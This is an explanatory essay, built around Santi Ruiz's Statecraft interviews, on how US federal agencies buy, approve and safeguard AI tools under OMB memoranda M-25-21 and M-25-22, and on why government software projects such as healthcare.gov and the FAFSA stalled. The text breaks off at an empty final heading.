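# Santi Ruiz's Statecraft interviews on how US federal agencies adopt AI

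## What Statecraft is and which rules govern AI in federal agencies

Statecraft is a newsletter and podcast in which the journalist Santi Ruiz interviews people who have made, carried out or studied government policy, mostly in the United States. Some guests have dealt with direction from the White House, how agencies build and buy software, or how they hire, all of which affect how quickly a federal agency can adopt artificial intelligence.

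Statecraft began in 2023 at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank where Ruiz was editorial director. He first planned "exit interviews" with civil servants who had left government and could now speak freely about it, but later widened the series to include political scientists, economists, elected officials and people still in office. Editors trim the conversations for length and clarity, and the newsletter carries the full transcripts. The podcast had reached 82 episodes by 12 November 2026. In September 2026 Ruiz told listeners that he was now journalist-in-residence at the new School of Government & Policy at Johns Hopkins University, and a month later he introduced Leah Sargeant as his successor at IFP.

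### The episodes that bear on federal AI

Two of the episodes below, with Dean Ball and Michael Kratsios, deal directly with AI policy. Both men worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises and coordinates agencies but does not control their budgets. The other episodes concern software, data, hiring or the upheaval of 2025.

| Guest | Post | Date | Subject |
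|---|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball | Had just left OSTP as senior policy advisor for AI | 10 September 2025 | AI: writing the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 strategy |
| Michael Kratsios | Director of OSTP | 23 October 2025 | AI and science policy |
| Jennifer Pahlka | Former deputy US chief technology officer | 2024 | Government software and hiring |
| Jeremy Singer | President of the College Board; spent six months at the Department of Education | 26 February 2026 | Software: repairing the federal student aid form |
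| No guest (a first-person essay) | None | 5 March 2026 | Data: why federal datasets are hard to use |
| Judge Glock | Director of research, Manhattan Institute | 21 August 2025 | Hiring: what states changed in their civil services |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) | 16 December 2025 | Hiring, firing and performance reviews |
| Dean Karlan | Former chief economist, US Agency for International Development (USAID) | 31 July 2025 | Foreign aid, and the cuts that DOGE made there |

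DOGE is the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit. Ruiz also wrote two essays about it, in March and July 2025, and the first essay is first on the newsletter's list of most popular posts. An October 2026 conversation with Caleb Watney also starts from AI, but it is about the money that AI may bring to philanthropy.

The descriptions of the episodes from late July 2025 to mid-March 2026 do not mention the White House rules on agency AI or the security approval that federal software needs. A guest's remark about a student aid form or a hiring rule may well apply to AI too, but showing that it does requires separate evidence.

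### What an interview can establish

These interviews are good evidence of how a process looked to one participant, including who had to agree to a draft, where it waited, and what people did to get it moving again. Readers can't infer much from them about how common a problem is, because Ruiz chooses guests who have something to tell rather than a representative sample. Guests also can't easily show what caused a delay, since most have seen only one agency at one time and have nothing to compare it with. Glock is a partial exception because he came to discuss a paper that he and Renu Mukherjee had written on civil service reform in the states, and readers can check that paper.

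The circumstances of particular episodes also matter. Kratsios was in office when Ruiz interviewed him, Ruiz was limited to certain topics, and the White House had not cleared the full video when the episode came out. Ball is Ruiz's friend and has played on a trivia team with him, although Ruiz told listeners that he did not agree with Ball on everything. Ruiz had attacked DOGE's cuts to lifesaving aid in print before he interviewed Karlan, whom the DOGE team had forced out.

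IFP also campaigns for particular policies. Ruiz helped the economists Pierre Azoulay and Dan Gross turn their research on university overhead costs into an IFP policy brief, and later had them on the show to discuss it. Several other guests were IFP colleagues. Listeners probably hear more from people with ideas for fixing government than from people who think the existing procedures are about right.

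### From an official's idea to daily use

The formal rules start with the president, who steers agencies by executive order, a signed directive to the executive branch. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding instructions to agencies, then turns the order into a memorandum with tasks and deadlines. President Trump signed an order on AI in January 2025, and OMB followed it with two memoranda on 3 April. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. Its *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers how they buy it. Both also carry out laws that Congress passed, so a new president can rewrite such memoranda but cannot simply do without them. Neither applies to national security systems.

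Suppose an official at an agency that pays disability benefits wants a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, to review medical files and recommend whether each person's payments should continue.

**Purchase.** The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the general rulebook for federal buying, still applies, and M-25-22 adds steps for AI. The official's agency first convenes a team, probably including specialists in contracting, cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights, law and budgets. The team lists the risks and makes an early judgement about whether the use is likely to be "high-impact", the category that triggers extra safeguards. It does this before the agency picks a vendor because the vendor will later have to supply documents for the safeguards, and the agency should tell bidders so in its request for proposals.

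The agency next conducts market research and, where practicable, holds demonstrations under conditions close to its own. It must test the competing products as far as it can before choosing one. Its contract must permanently bar the vendor from training commercial models on the agency's non-public data without explicit consent. The contract must also protect the agency against lock-in, where changing vendors becomes too expensive to consider, for instance by giving it rights to move its data and models elsewhere. After the award, the agency must be able to keep testing the system on data the vendor cannot see. None of these requirements apply to ordinary commercial products that include some AI, such as a word processor that corrects grammar.

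Because the tool is a language model, two later sets of rules apply or may apply to it. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to add new terms to their procurement policies and give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. According to GovExec (2025), models must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty. The administration's stated target was "woke" AI. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Around the end of September 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's shared purchasing, issued its own AI contract clause as a deviation from the standing regulation. According to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), some people who had commented on the clause were relieved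 to have it but still worried about how it would work in practice.

**Authority to operate.** Before anyone uses the tool, an agency official must grant an authority to operate (ATO), the formal security approval that every federal information system needs. The ATO comes from information security policy that long predates the AI memoranda. OMB keeps it separate from the decision to accept the risks of a particular use of AI. The benefits tool therefore needs two approvals, and a secure system can still give bad advice about who is disabled.

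M-25-21 defines high-impact AI as AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, access to government services, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. OMB also lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including deciding whether someone stays eligible for a benefit. A tool used for that purpose stays in the category even if a caseworker reviews every recommendation. It could leave the category if it only put the pages of a file in order, because an official could then state in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who is responsible for AI there, that no decision rested mainly on its output.

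Whether an AI use counts as high-risk can depend on how an agency reads those three words. M-25-22 paraphrases them as "the primary basis", which is narrower, though it defers to M-25-21 for the definition. In hiring, for example, OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-risk includes pre-employment screening, yet in August 2026 OPM advised agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside that category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

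**Safeguards.** For a high-impact tool the agency must complete seven minimum practices:

- test the tool before deployment, in a way that reflects real conditions;
- write an impact assessment covering purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights, with comments from a reviewer inside the agency who had no part in development and a signature from the person accepting the risk;
- monitor the tool once it is running;
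- train the staff who use it;
- keep human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
- give people whom a decision harms a timely human review and, when appropriate, an appeal;
- offer users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

An agency that cannot meet these practices must stop using the AI, with two exceptions. A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it, though the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. The chief AI officer may also waive a practice for a specific system after finding in writing that compliance would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary.

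Finally, the agency adds the tool to its AI use case inventory, a list of the ways it uses AI. It must update the inventory at least once a year, send it to OMB and post a public version. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

### What changed from the Biden-era rules

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which OMB had issued under President Biden in 2024, and M-25-22 replaced a companion memorandum on buying AI. The Trump administration presented the change as a sharp break. In a White House statement, Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The White House fact sheet *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025) promised to remove burdensome reporting requirements.

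OMB kept M-24-10's requirements for chief AI officers, inventories, impact assessments, testing before deployment and human oversight. Dennis Hirsch, a law professor at Ohio State University, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the old and new rules overlapped more than he had expected. OMB also merged M-24-10's two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, into one. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the merger would make the process easier for agencies because they now have to make only one determination.

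The losses fall mostly on the people affected by the decisions. M-24-10 required agencies to give public notice of such systems in plain language, look for and reduce discrimination, and let people opt out of some AI decisions. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, compares the two memoranda item by item and finds that agencies must now document possible effects on civil rights and offer appeals afterwards. The disability claimant can still contest a decision, but can no longer opt out and may never learn that a model contributed to it. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* adds that copying a person's likeness without consent and uses involving election infrastructure are no longer on the list of presumed cases.

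Langevin describes the new waiver test as broader than the old one, while Brookings treats the waiver process as carried over. Brookings is closer to the text, because M-24-10 already allowed a waiver where compliance would impede critical operations. The exemption for pilots matters more in practice, since new tools will often start as pilots.

### The rules in December 2026

Both memoranda still appear to be in force. The White House list of OMB memoranda, which runs to late June 2026, includes both and shows no replacement for either. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) updated its own AI directive in September, adding code-sharing language that follows M-25-21.

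On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), explains that the order does not change earlier documents or which technologies federal law covers. A National Institutes of Health (NIH) notice, *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), therefore uses the existing legal definition of AI with one word changed.

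FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the DHS directive also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including the ban on improper large-scale surveillance, as long as the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that such a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no end date. OMB requires agencies to report and publish waivers of the seven minimum practices, but this requirement does not obviously apply to a prohibition that a department wrote for itself.

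Agencies have a poor record of following the memoranda under both parties. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which fewer than 40 percent of the actions required by earlier federal AI rules could be verified, and nearly half of agencies had not published an inventory although they demonstrably used machine learning. Her reading of the compliance plans that agencies posted in late 2025 suggests that capacity accounts for much of the difference between agencies. GSA has a dedicated AI safety team to review possible high-impact uses. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small body whose work touches bail, sentencing and risk assessment, expected to need no waivers and was still writing the procedure for granting them.

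## The case for direction from the White House: Dean Ball and Michael Kratsios

Agencies often fail to do what OMB's memoranda tell them, so binding instructions are clearly not enough to make them adopt AI, or adopt it carefully. Dean Ball, who organized the writing of the AI Action Plan, thinks that White House attention matters more. "If the White House cares, it'll get done," he told Ruiz in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. The case for this view is strong. A cabinet secretary gets more requests than the department has staff to meet, and has good reason to start with those the president will ask about. Officials lower down run less risk in trying something new if the president has publicly endorsed it. So even a document without legal force can change what an agency does if the right people support it.

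The Action Plan was a document of this kind. Trump's order of 23 January 2025 gave his advisers 180 days to produce it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists Michael Kratsios, White House AI adviser David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio as its authors, but Ball says he wrote it.

### Holding the pen

Ball called OSTP the "little brother" of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy. When he arrived, he asked former OSTP staff, going back to Bill Clinton's second term, how they had got anything done with so little formal power. They told him that job titles mattered little. He concluded that he should be helpful enough that others wanted him in their meetings. On the advice of an earlier Statecraft guest, he also visited the agencies he would work with most.

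Ball also held the pen, Washington's term for keeping the master draft. In an interagency process, a draft circulates among the agencies it affects, which send back changes that may contradict each other. Whoever holds the pen decides between them, which gave Ball a good deal of power over the text.

Because the plan would recommend and not command, Ball was free to design his own review. He did not want the whole government commenting on every page. A career official he had never met might send a long list of objections that he had no way to weigh, the draft might leak, and the review might drag on. He therefore proceeded as follows:

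1. He divided the plan into several dozen objectives, each with a paragraph of explanation and a handful of recommended actions.
2. He sent each objective only to the agencies it named and to any others that he thought had a stake in it. An agency named in one of five actions received all five, so that it could see what surrounded its own task. The Commerce Department, which appears throughout, received nearly everything.
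3. He negotiated the wording with each agency separately. In effect he ran 20 to 40 reviews at once.
4. Offices inside the White House received the complete draft about a month before publication and could comment on any of it.
5. Agencies saw the complete plan at the very last minute, but Ball asked each of them to approve only its own passages.

He also used AI to simulate some of these reviews. He would ask it what objections an agency was likely to raise, then change the draft or prepare an answer. That way, when a National Science Foundation veteran told him an idea was not feasible, he would already have thought about it. He did not tell Ruiz how often the simulated objections matched the real ones.

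The method was fast, but it depended on Ball knowing which agencies had a stake in each issue. He defended the ordinary interagency process as "good and necessary", because a young White House aide with an idea may not know that the State Department is already working on the same thing. An agency that Ball overlooked could not correct him until the end. He also complained to Ruiz about memos from the permanent bureaucracy that gave him two hours to approve a recommendation and none of the background. The agencies had far longer to read their passages of the Action Plan, but they too had to judge a part without seeing the whole. Ball also described a cruder way to control a review, which is to classify a discussion so that fewer people can attend, and he wondered why the whole government could not share a Google Doc.

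By late April, about three-quarters of the draft matched the published version. Ball spent most of the next two and a half months with the agencies. He spent some of that time on wording and much of it visiting agency leaders to win their support. He told Ruiz that no agency head called the West Wing in surprise when the plan came out.

### How a recommendation becomes an action

The White House used the plan's launch in July 2025 to show every department how much it cared about the plan. The president, the vice president and five cabinet secretaries took part. Ball had expected harsh press coverage, but it was fairly kind, and he thought this gave the plan prestige inside the administration. In his last two or three weeks, he noticed many more officials asking for OSTP's opinion because they wanted to carry the plan out.

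If an agency stalls, Ball advises finding out what is in the way and trying to settle it with the agency directly. If that fails, someone calls the president's chief of staff. The call works only while senior White House officials remain interested. Ball put the chief of staff's planning horizon at about ten days, and most of the plan's recommendations will take much longer.

Ball's remedy is what he called a forcing function, a fixed event that makes delay embarrassing. In his experience, agencies carry out the parts of an executive order that have deadlines. An event where the president will speak works even better, because nobody wants to be unready for it. For example, the plan recommends a proving ground where the Defense Department can test autonomous systems, and Ball suggested scheduling a visit by the president or the defense secretary to get it built.

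By this standard the plan's own passage on AI inside government looks weak. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) makes six recommendations there:

- make the council of agencies' chief AI officers the main place for coordinating adoption;
- let agencies lend each other staff with AI skills;
- have GSA run a "procurement toolbox" from which any agency can choose among several models;
- set up a program with GSA to pass AI tools from one agency to another;
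- require agencies to give every employee who could benefit from a frontier language model access to one, with training, as far as practicable;
- bring together agencies that serve large numbers of people, under OMB, to try out AI in those services.

None of the six has a deadline, and three put no agency in charge. The fifth begins with "Mandate", but someone with authority over agencies would still have to issue the mandate. Kratsios was more optimistic when the plan came out, saying that agencies could complete all of its actions in six months to a year, according to FedScoop.

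### Kratsios and Vought on running agencies from the center

Kratsios shares Ball's belief in attention from the top. He told Statecraft (2025) in October that no part of the Executive Office of the President, including OSTP, has a budget "to really do anything". Science and technology are spread across the Energy Department's laboratories, the National Science Foundation, NASA and many others, and he is most excited by meetings of all their heads. Like Ball, he cited the July launch, where Trump spoke about AI for half an hour. He said that everyone in the cabinet now wanted to take part, and that each secretary brought legal powers that OSTP lacks.

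A year earlier, when he was an executive at Scale AI, Kratsios drew a distinction that makes the case harder to apply to agencies' own use of AI. He was speaking on a panel that Ruiz published as Statecraft's *How to Rebuild the Arsenal of Democracy*. He defined "national" technology policy as covering matters such as research priorities and export controls, where the White House brings the agencies together. "Federal" technology policy covers how the government uses technology in its own work. Individual agencies decide what software to buy and whether to move to the cloud, and the federal chief information officer at OMB coordinates them. An agency's choice of an AI tool is mostly a matter of federal technology policy, so a president can talk constantly about AI, meaning chips and data centers, without putting much pressure on a benefits office to change how it reviews files.

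OMB has more power over agencies than OSTP does, and Russ Vought, who ran it in Trump's first term and runs it again now, has argued for using that power. In Statecraft's interview *How to Defend Presidential Authority*, recorded in February 2024, he said a president can run the executive branch by giving directions to cabinet secretaries and trusting them to pass these down, or by using offices such as OMB to press agencies directly, as Franklin Roosevelt and Richard Nixon did. Vought called the second approach the only way to run a modern government. He said secretaries are often traveling and can rarely judge trade-offs across departments. During the pandemic, he would reach an agreement with the head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the agency would then send back a document that read as if the two men had never spoken.

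Vought's account also suggests why some of OMB's instructions have no effect. OMB has budget offices, each overseeing a group of agencies, and a separate management side. Vought said that a proposal from the management side does not happen unless the budget offices have taken it up. The federal chief information officer, whose office handles AI in agencies, is on the management side. Vought wasn't talking about AI, but his remark gives a reason to doubt that a memorandum on AI will change what an agency does if its budget examiner never mentions it.

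Ball and Vought agree that a president should work through a clear chain of command, and Vought objected to "czars" who work across departments without a defined role. They differ on how much the White House should direct. Ball described an administration that leaves most agency rules to cabinet secretaries whom the president knows well, which is close to the approach Vought rejected. Ball also saw the White House's central staff shrink in late May 2025, when Rubio, who heads both the NSC and the State Department, reorganized the NSC and its AI work moved to OSTP. The change raised OSTP's standing inside the White House but probably weakened it in dealings with agencies, because cabinet secretaries find it much harder to resist a White House coalition that includes the NSC.

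### Ruiz's objections

Ruiz suggested to Ball that a system that relies on a few trusted principals will back up when everything has to go through them. He cited press reports from May 2025 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was personally approving every contract above $100,000. At the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of his department, more than 200 contracts were awaiting his approval and another 5,700 were due to expire that year. Some were bulk orders of office supplies.

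Ball accepted that this was a failure of the management style he had been praising, though he said a company could fail in the same way. He argued that Trump does not micromanage, and that some secretaries delegate readily while others do not. He added that when a secretary insists on seeing everything, the deputies have a reason to become chokepoints too, because none of them wants junior staff going over their heads. Neither man mentioned an AI contract in the NOAA backlog, but a rule that covers every purchase above $100,000 would also cover AI, so even a secretary who is enthusiastic about AI can take weeks to approve a purchase.

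Ruiz also doubted that OSTP had enough people. It had 25 or 30 when Ball left, while former staff said Biden's OSTP had about 150. Ball claimed that the smaller office had achieved considerably more. He said that if it had ten people for biotechnology and ten for biosecurity, they would spend their time fighting over who handled which issue. That is a fair point about writing a plan, but Ruiz replied that carrying one out is different, because a principal who wants regular progress reports from the intelligence agencies needs many staff to get them. Ball largely conceded and said that OSTP would have to hire, even if that led to some turf wars.

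"Writing it was hard enough, but the hard part is the implementation," Ball told Statecraft. He described himself as a communicator. Knowing how a language model works did not help him get an intelligence agency to do something, and he had advised the White House to look for people who already had relationships in the agencies. He had also concluded that the White House was a poor place to develop new ideas, and that people should arrive with theirs finished. These were among his reasons for leaving only weeks after the launch. His interview is therefore good evidence about how to write such a plan and get agencies to agree to it, but he could offer mostly expectations about whether they then did what they had agreed to.

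### What the agency inventories show

The yearly AI use case inventories provide a rough outside check. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses in the 2025 inventories, 69 percent more than in 2024 and five times the 710 of 2023. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 uses and 105 percent growth, because it starts from a 2024 total of 1,757, while Brookings' growth figure implies about 2,130 for that year. Brookings also counts 41 reporting agencies, compared with Government Executive's 56.

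By Brookings' count, the number of reported uses tripled between 2023 and 2024, before the Action Plan existed. Agencies added about 1,400 uses that year and about 1,500 the next. The totals show no sign that the plan sped up adoption, though it is early to expect one, since agencies had to file their 2025 inventories by late January 2026, six months after the launch. The growth is more consistent with the broader claim about White House attention, since Biden also issued an order and a memorandum pressing agencies to use AI. But it is equally consistent with AI becoming more useful, and Brookings adds that some of the increase probably comes from clearer instructions about what to report.

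Brookings' 11 interviews with current and former employees of eight agencies give Ball better support. In many cases, White House directives under both Biden and Trump had given technologists cover to try something new, which is the mechanism Ball described. Several who had turned a pilot into a working system also stressed their own supervisor's backing. The interviewees had no plan of their own to defend. But the sample is small, and the study also suggests that the White House can discourage adoption. Some staff may have become more reluctant to use AI because the administration linked it to DOGE's job cuts.

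A count of uses also does not measure how many people use a tool, how well it works, or whether it saves time or improves a service. Nearly 60 percent of the uses with a known stage of development were still pilots or had not yet been deployed. Agencies also differed in what they counted. Some listed ordinary statistical software, occasionally more than once, while others left it out. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies report certain widely used commercial AI in consolidated form, so a chatbot that thousands of employees use daily may add less to the total than a few small experiments. Brookings points out that the inventories also omit AI deployed through DOGE.

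The distribution of AI uses across agencies may be more informative than the total. Five agencies (the Department of Health and Human Services, NASA, the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Energy Department and the Justice Department) accounted for just over half of the uses in 2025. Agencies with more than 15,000 employees reported an average of 211 uses each, compared with 48 at midsize agencies and five at small ones. The large agencies' share of the total rose from 69 to 76 percent in a year. Small agencies heard the same speeches as large ones and received most of the same memoranda. Some have less need for AI, and a big agency will list more projects than a small one, but Brookings thinks uneven staff and resources may also explain part of the gap, and White House attention does not supply either.

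The record is worst on safeguards. Brookings found 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories, and more than 85 percent of those already deployed lacked some of the risk-management information that OMB requires. The safeguards themselves may have existed, since an agency can test a system without recording it, but outsiders could not check. Agencies also applied the high-impact label inconsistently. Two offices in the Justice Department listed what appears to be the same tool, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, and only one called it high-impact. Among uses that Brookings could match across years, 32 lost their high-risk status in 2025. In more than half of those cases, the agency's reason was that the output was not "the principal basis" for a decision.

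M-25-21 gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put these safeguards in place, so it is a fair test of Ball's rule about dates. For the FedScoop article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, Wilkinson asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had met the requirements, some had reclassified their uses, some still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. The Labor Department told FedScoop that it had paused or ended any use that fell short, and its new inventory listed just one use as high-impact. FedScoop also found that several other agencies had edited their inventories at about the same time, adding detail in some cases and removing the high-impact label in others.

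The deadline did get agencies to act, as Ball would have predicted, and some of the relabeling may have been correct. But changing a label takes much less work than testing a system, and a deadline alone gives an agency no reason to do the extra work. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) reviewed the first year under the new guidance and described "progress on paper, but gaps in practice". It found that agencies were adopting AI quickly, but often with fewer resources and unclear requirements.

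## The case for building and buying software differently: Jennifer Pahlka and guests who repaired federal systems

Healthcare.gov had nearly everything that Ball thinks a federal project needs. Americans were to use the site to buy insurance under President Obama's main domestic law, so the White House cared a lot about it, and Congress had set a deadline. Yet it served eight people on its first day in 2013, according to a figure Statecraft put to Jennifer Pahlka in 2024. Pahlka had helped found the US Digital Service (USDS), a team of technologists inside government who repaired public services. She differs from Ball on what holds agencies back, arguing that an order can make officials want a working system but helps little if they don't know how to build, buy or run one.

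Pahlka accepted most of the usual explanations for healthcare.gov's failure. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which was responsible for the site, built few things for the public. It had two or three years, and procurement is so slow that it pretty much had to use vendors it already had under contract. But she thought people overlooked the lack of a product manager. A project manager gets the work done, while a product manager decides what the software should do. CMS assumed there was nothing to decide, so it derived a list of requirements from the law, the regulations and the security rules, and tried to meet them all at once.

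Some people on the project had suggested opening the site to one kind of customer and adding others later. Everyone else could have enrolled through call centers and in-person offices, which were better at complicated cases. The suggestion was rejected, so the team tried to handle every rare case from the first day, including a small group of immigrants whose eligibility was very hard to express in code. Pahlka granted that a staged launch can leave out vulnerable people at first, but she said that a site built to serve everyone immediately will very often serve nobody.

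### Waterfall, agile and the staged launch

Software developers call the older method waterfall. A team gathers all the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the system, and nobody is supposed to go back to an earlier stage. Users don't touch the software until the end. In agile development, a team builds a small working piece, watches people use it, and uses what it learns to decide what to build next.

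Pahlka's example of agile was Direct File, a website where people could file federal taxes for free with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In 2024, its first season, the IRS opened it to a small part of the population and received about 141,000 returns. Journalists called Pahlka to ask why the government would serve so few people. She pointed out that Yelp had started in San Francisco and added other cities as it improved.

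In Statecraft's *When FAFSA Broke, They Called This Guy*, Jeremy Singer described dealing with the results of the older method at the Department of Education. The FAFSA is the form that about 17 million students a year use to apply for financial aid. Congress had told the department to cut it from about 100 questions to 36 and to fill in much of the rest from IRS records. The new form was due in October 2023 but opened at the very end of that year. Colleges waited months longer for the records they needed, and some of those records were wrong.

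Singer partly blamed the law, because Congress had specified how the form should work as well as what it should achieve. One senator, for example, wanted to help homeless applicants, who have no address to list. The resulting text appeared to every applicant and confused many who had homes, but the department could not legally remove it. Singer thought Congress should have required that homeless applicants be able to understand the section, and let the team work out how through testing.

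When Singer arrived in June 2024, the White House, the education secretary and the colleges all wanted the next year's form on 1 October, although the team was still fixing bugs in the current one. He persuaded them to wait and ran three trial releases over six weeks. His rule of thumb was that a team can usually diagnose a bug once about ten people have run into it. A trial with a few hundred students would reveal any problem that affected one user in ten, while a trial with tens of thousands would reveal problems that affected one in a thousand. The full form opened on 18 November. Ball is probably right that deadlines get officials moving, but they can't always make software ready sooner, and promising a date in public makes it harder to admit that the software isn't ready.

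### Why a good contractor can still fail

Pahlka told Statecraft about a large state project whose request for proposals, the document in which a government describes what it wants to buy, contained 6,700 requirements. The contractor fulfills such a contract by satisfying each requirement, whether or not users need it, and has no reason to do the important things first. The list never requires that the software work for its users, because that is too vague to put in a contract. Even a contractor with excellent product managers will fail under those terms. Federal contracts can go wrong in the same way.

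Even with a better contract, someone has to settle the many ambiguities in laws and regulations while the software is being written. At CMS, the policy staff wanted doctors to read nine definitions of a medical group before they joined a new payment program. Natalie Kates, who worked on the project, cut them to two. If no official settles such questions, the contractor either gets stuck or makes what are really policy decisions itself. Pahlka therefore wants someone in government to own the product, and she said the best contractors insist on it.

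The FAFSA had no such person. Singer told Statecraft that the chief operating officer of the student aid office should have been in charge, but also had to run the office's huge loan business. Four main vendors each built part of the system and used separate communication systems, so they had to share information by email and text message to release new code. Nobody in the department could check whether a vendor's progress reports were true or its code was any good, and Singer believes officials did not know how much trouble they were in until close to the launch. He thinks a project of this kind needs 15 to 20 senior technical people on the government's side.

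The guests disagreed about who should write the code. Danny Werfel, then IRS commissioner, advised Singer that an agency with a single vendor should pay a second one to stay up to speed, so that it can credibly threaten to switch. Singer doubted that agencies could build most of their software themselves when they compete with Google for engineers. Wally Adeyemo, deputy Treasury secretary under President Biden, was more hopeful. In Statecraft's *How to Run the Treasury Department*, recorded in May 2025, he said that the government built Direct File with its own staff, which left the IRS with knowledge it could use on the next product. Pahlka didn't think the choice between staff and contractors was the main issue. Direct File shows that an agency can build a good product itself, but it was one narrow product, and all three guests' approaches would still require capable people in government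 to direct the work.

Officials also have reasons to buy from the usual firms. Adeyemo said that federal purchasing rules are slow because they are meant to prevent corruption and waste. Joel Burke, an American who worked for Estonia's government, described the personal risk to officials in Statecraft's *What Can We Learn From Estonia?*. If a Pentagon official gives a large contract to a promising startup and the project fails, Congress will hold hearings about waste, but few people will criticize the official for choosing Lockheed Martin.

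### Capacity and constraints

Pahlka says that when congressional staff ask her what new constraints and mandates they should impose on agencies, she asks how the existing ones are working, and the staff know they aren't working. She would rather Congress help agencies find and support capable people and remove some of the burdens on them. CMS improved after healthcare.gov partly because of Yadira Sanchez, who had been there for 24 years by 2024. The agency delivered its next big product, the doctors' payment program, on time and under budget.

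The biggest criticism Pahlka hears is that this approach works only where the digital service team is good. Critics argue that constraints are needed because many teams are weak and some agencies have none. Pahlka agrees that the weakness is real but replies that constraints don't make a weak team better, so each failure becomes an argument for more constraints.

Marina Nitze, who became chief technology officer of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) in 2013, described how agency staff can treat a law as stricter than it is. In Statecraft's *How to Salvage the VA*, she explained that the Paperwork Reduction Act makes agencies get White House approval before surveying more than nine people. VA staff took this to mean they could not talk to more than nine veterans about a website. USDS worked with the lawyers responsible for interpreting the act and got OMB to publish a memo saying this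 kind of research was exempt.

Before then, only eight of some 20 million veterans had ever used the VA's online application for health care, and officials wrongly concluded that veterans didn't use the internet. Nitze's colleagues filmed a homeless veteran who tried 12 times to apply and failed each time, mostly because the pages would not open. Her team built a simple form that worked, and two million veterans have since used it to enroll. But Nitze spent her first two years unable to hire anyone or spend any money, and the VA let her try the form only after its inspector general reported a backlog of more than 800,000 applications. She also credited the secretary, Bob McDonald, who made customer service scores part of people's performance plans.

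Pahlka's reply to her critics is less convincing about the years before a weak team improves, when the public is already using what it builds. Singer's story suggests a partial answer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, criticized both the failed FAFSA launch and the repair. Singer said its auditors faulted the department for missing training and documentation, and took up the time of people he needed for the new launch. He was defending his own project, but he accepted that someone should check such work. He thought auditors should ask whether an agile team was doing what makes agile development succeed. A Senate aide who had opposed him asked for help writing a rule that all government software must go through a trial release, and Singer was delighted. That would be another mandate, but one that good teams would meet anyway, and it would show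 a bad team its problems before the software went nationwide.

### Old systems and unreliable records

Even good teams have to work with the systems an agency already has. Adeyemo told Statecraft that the last major investment in the IRS's digital infrastructure was in the 1960s, and that its systems used COBOL, a very old programming language. They were also designed for people to deal with the IRS once a year, so when Congress ordered monthly child tax credit payments during the pandemic, the IRS had to find a separate way to send them. Paper returns filled its cafeterias because staff had to type in much of the information.

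Adeyemo blamed some of this on the way Congress counts savings. He said the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates how much revenue a bill will raise, counted revenue from hiring more IRS enforcement staff but not from better technology. He believed each dollar spent on technology would bring in ten dollars of unpaid tax, though he did not explain how he got that figure. If the estimates do leave technology out, Congress has less reason to pay for it.

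The data in these systems can also be poor. Statecraft's March 2026 essay *Ten Thoughts on Government Data* draws on more than a year's work with federal records on foreign students. The essay has no byline, and the Living Library, a website that reposts writing on governance, credits Ruiz. But the narrator belonged to the IFP team that turned these records into a public database, so the writer may well have been one of his colleagues. The records include departure dates and employers' addresses for only some of the students who work. In 2024 the government undercounted foreign students by 200,000, and nobody noticed for months until one user contacted the agency responsible.

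The essay attributes many of these problems to the system's purpose. Immigration officers use it to check whether a particular student may work, so nobody designed it to count how many students work. University staff know how to update a record, and federal staff know which fields the software fills in automatically, but hardly anyone understands both.

Burke said that in Estonia, agencies exchange data through a shared system called X-Road, and a person should never have to give the government the same information twice. He filed his taxes there in about five minutes. The simplified FAFSA applied the same idea to income data, and connecting the systems became part of the largest software project in the Education Department's history. Burke did not think the US could copy Estonia, which has 1.3 million people and chose not to buy outdated equipment after independence.

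### What happened to Direct File and USDS

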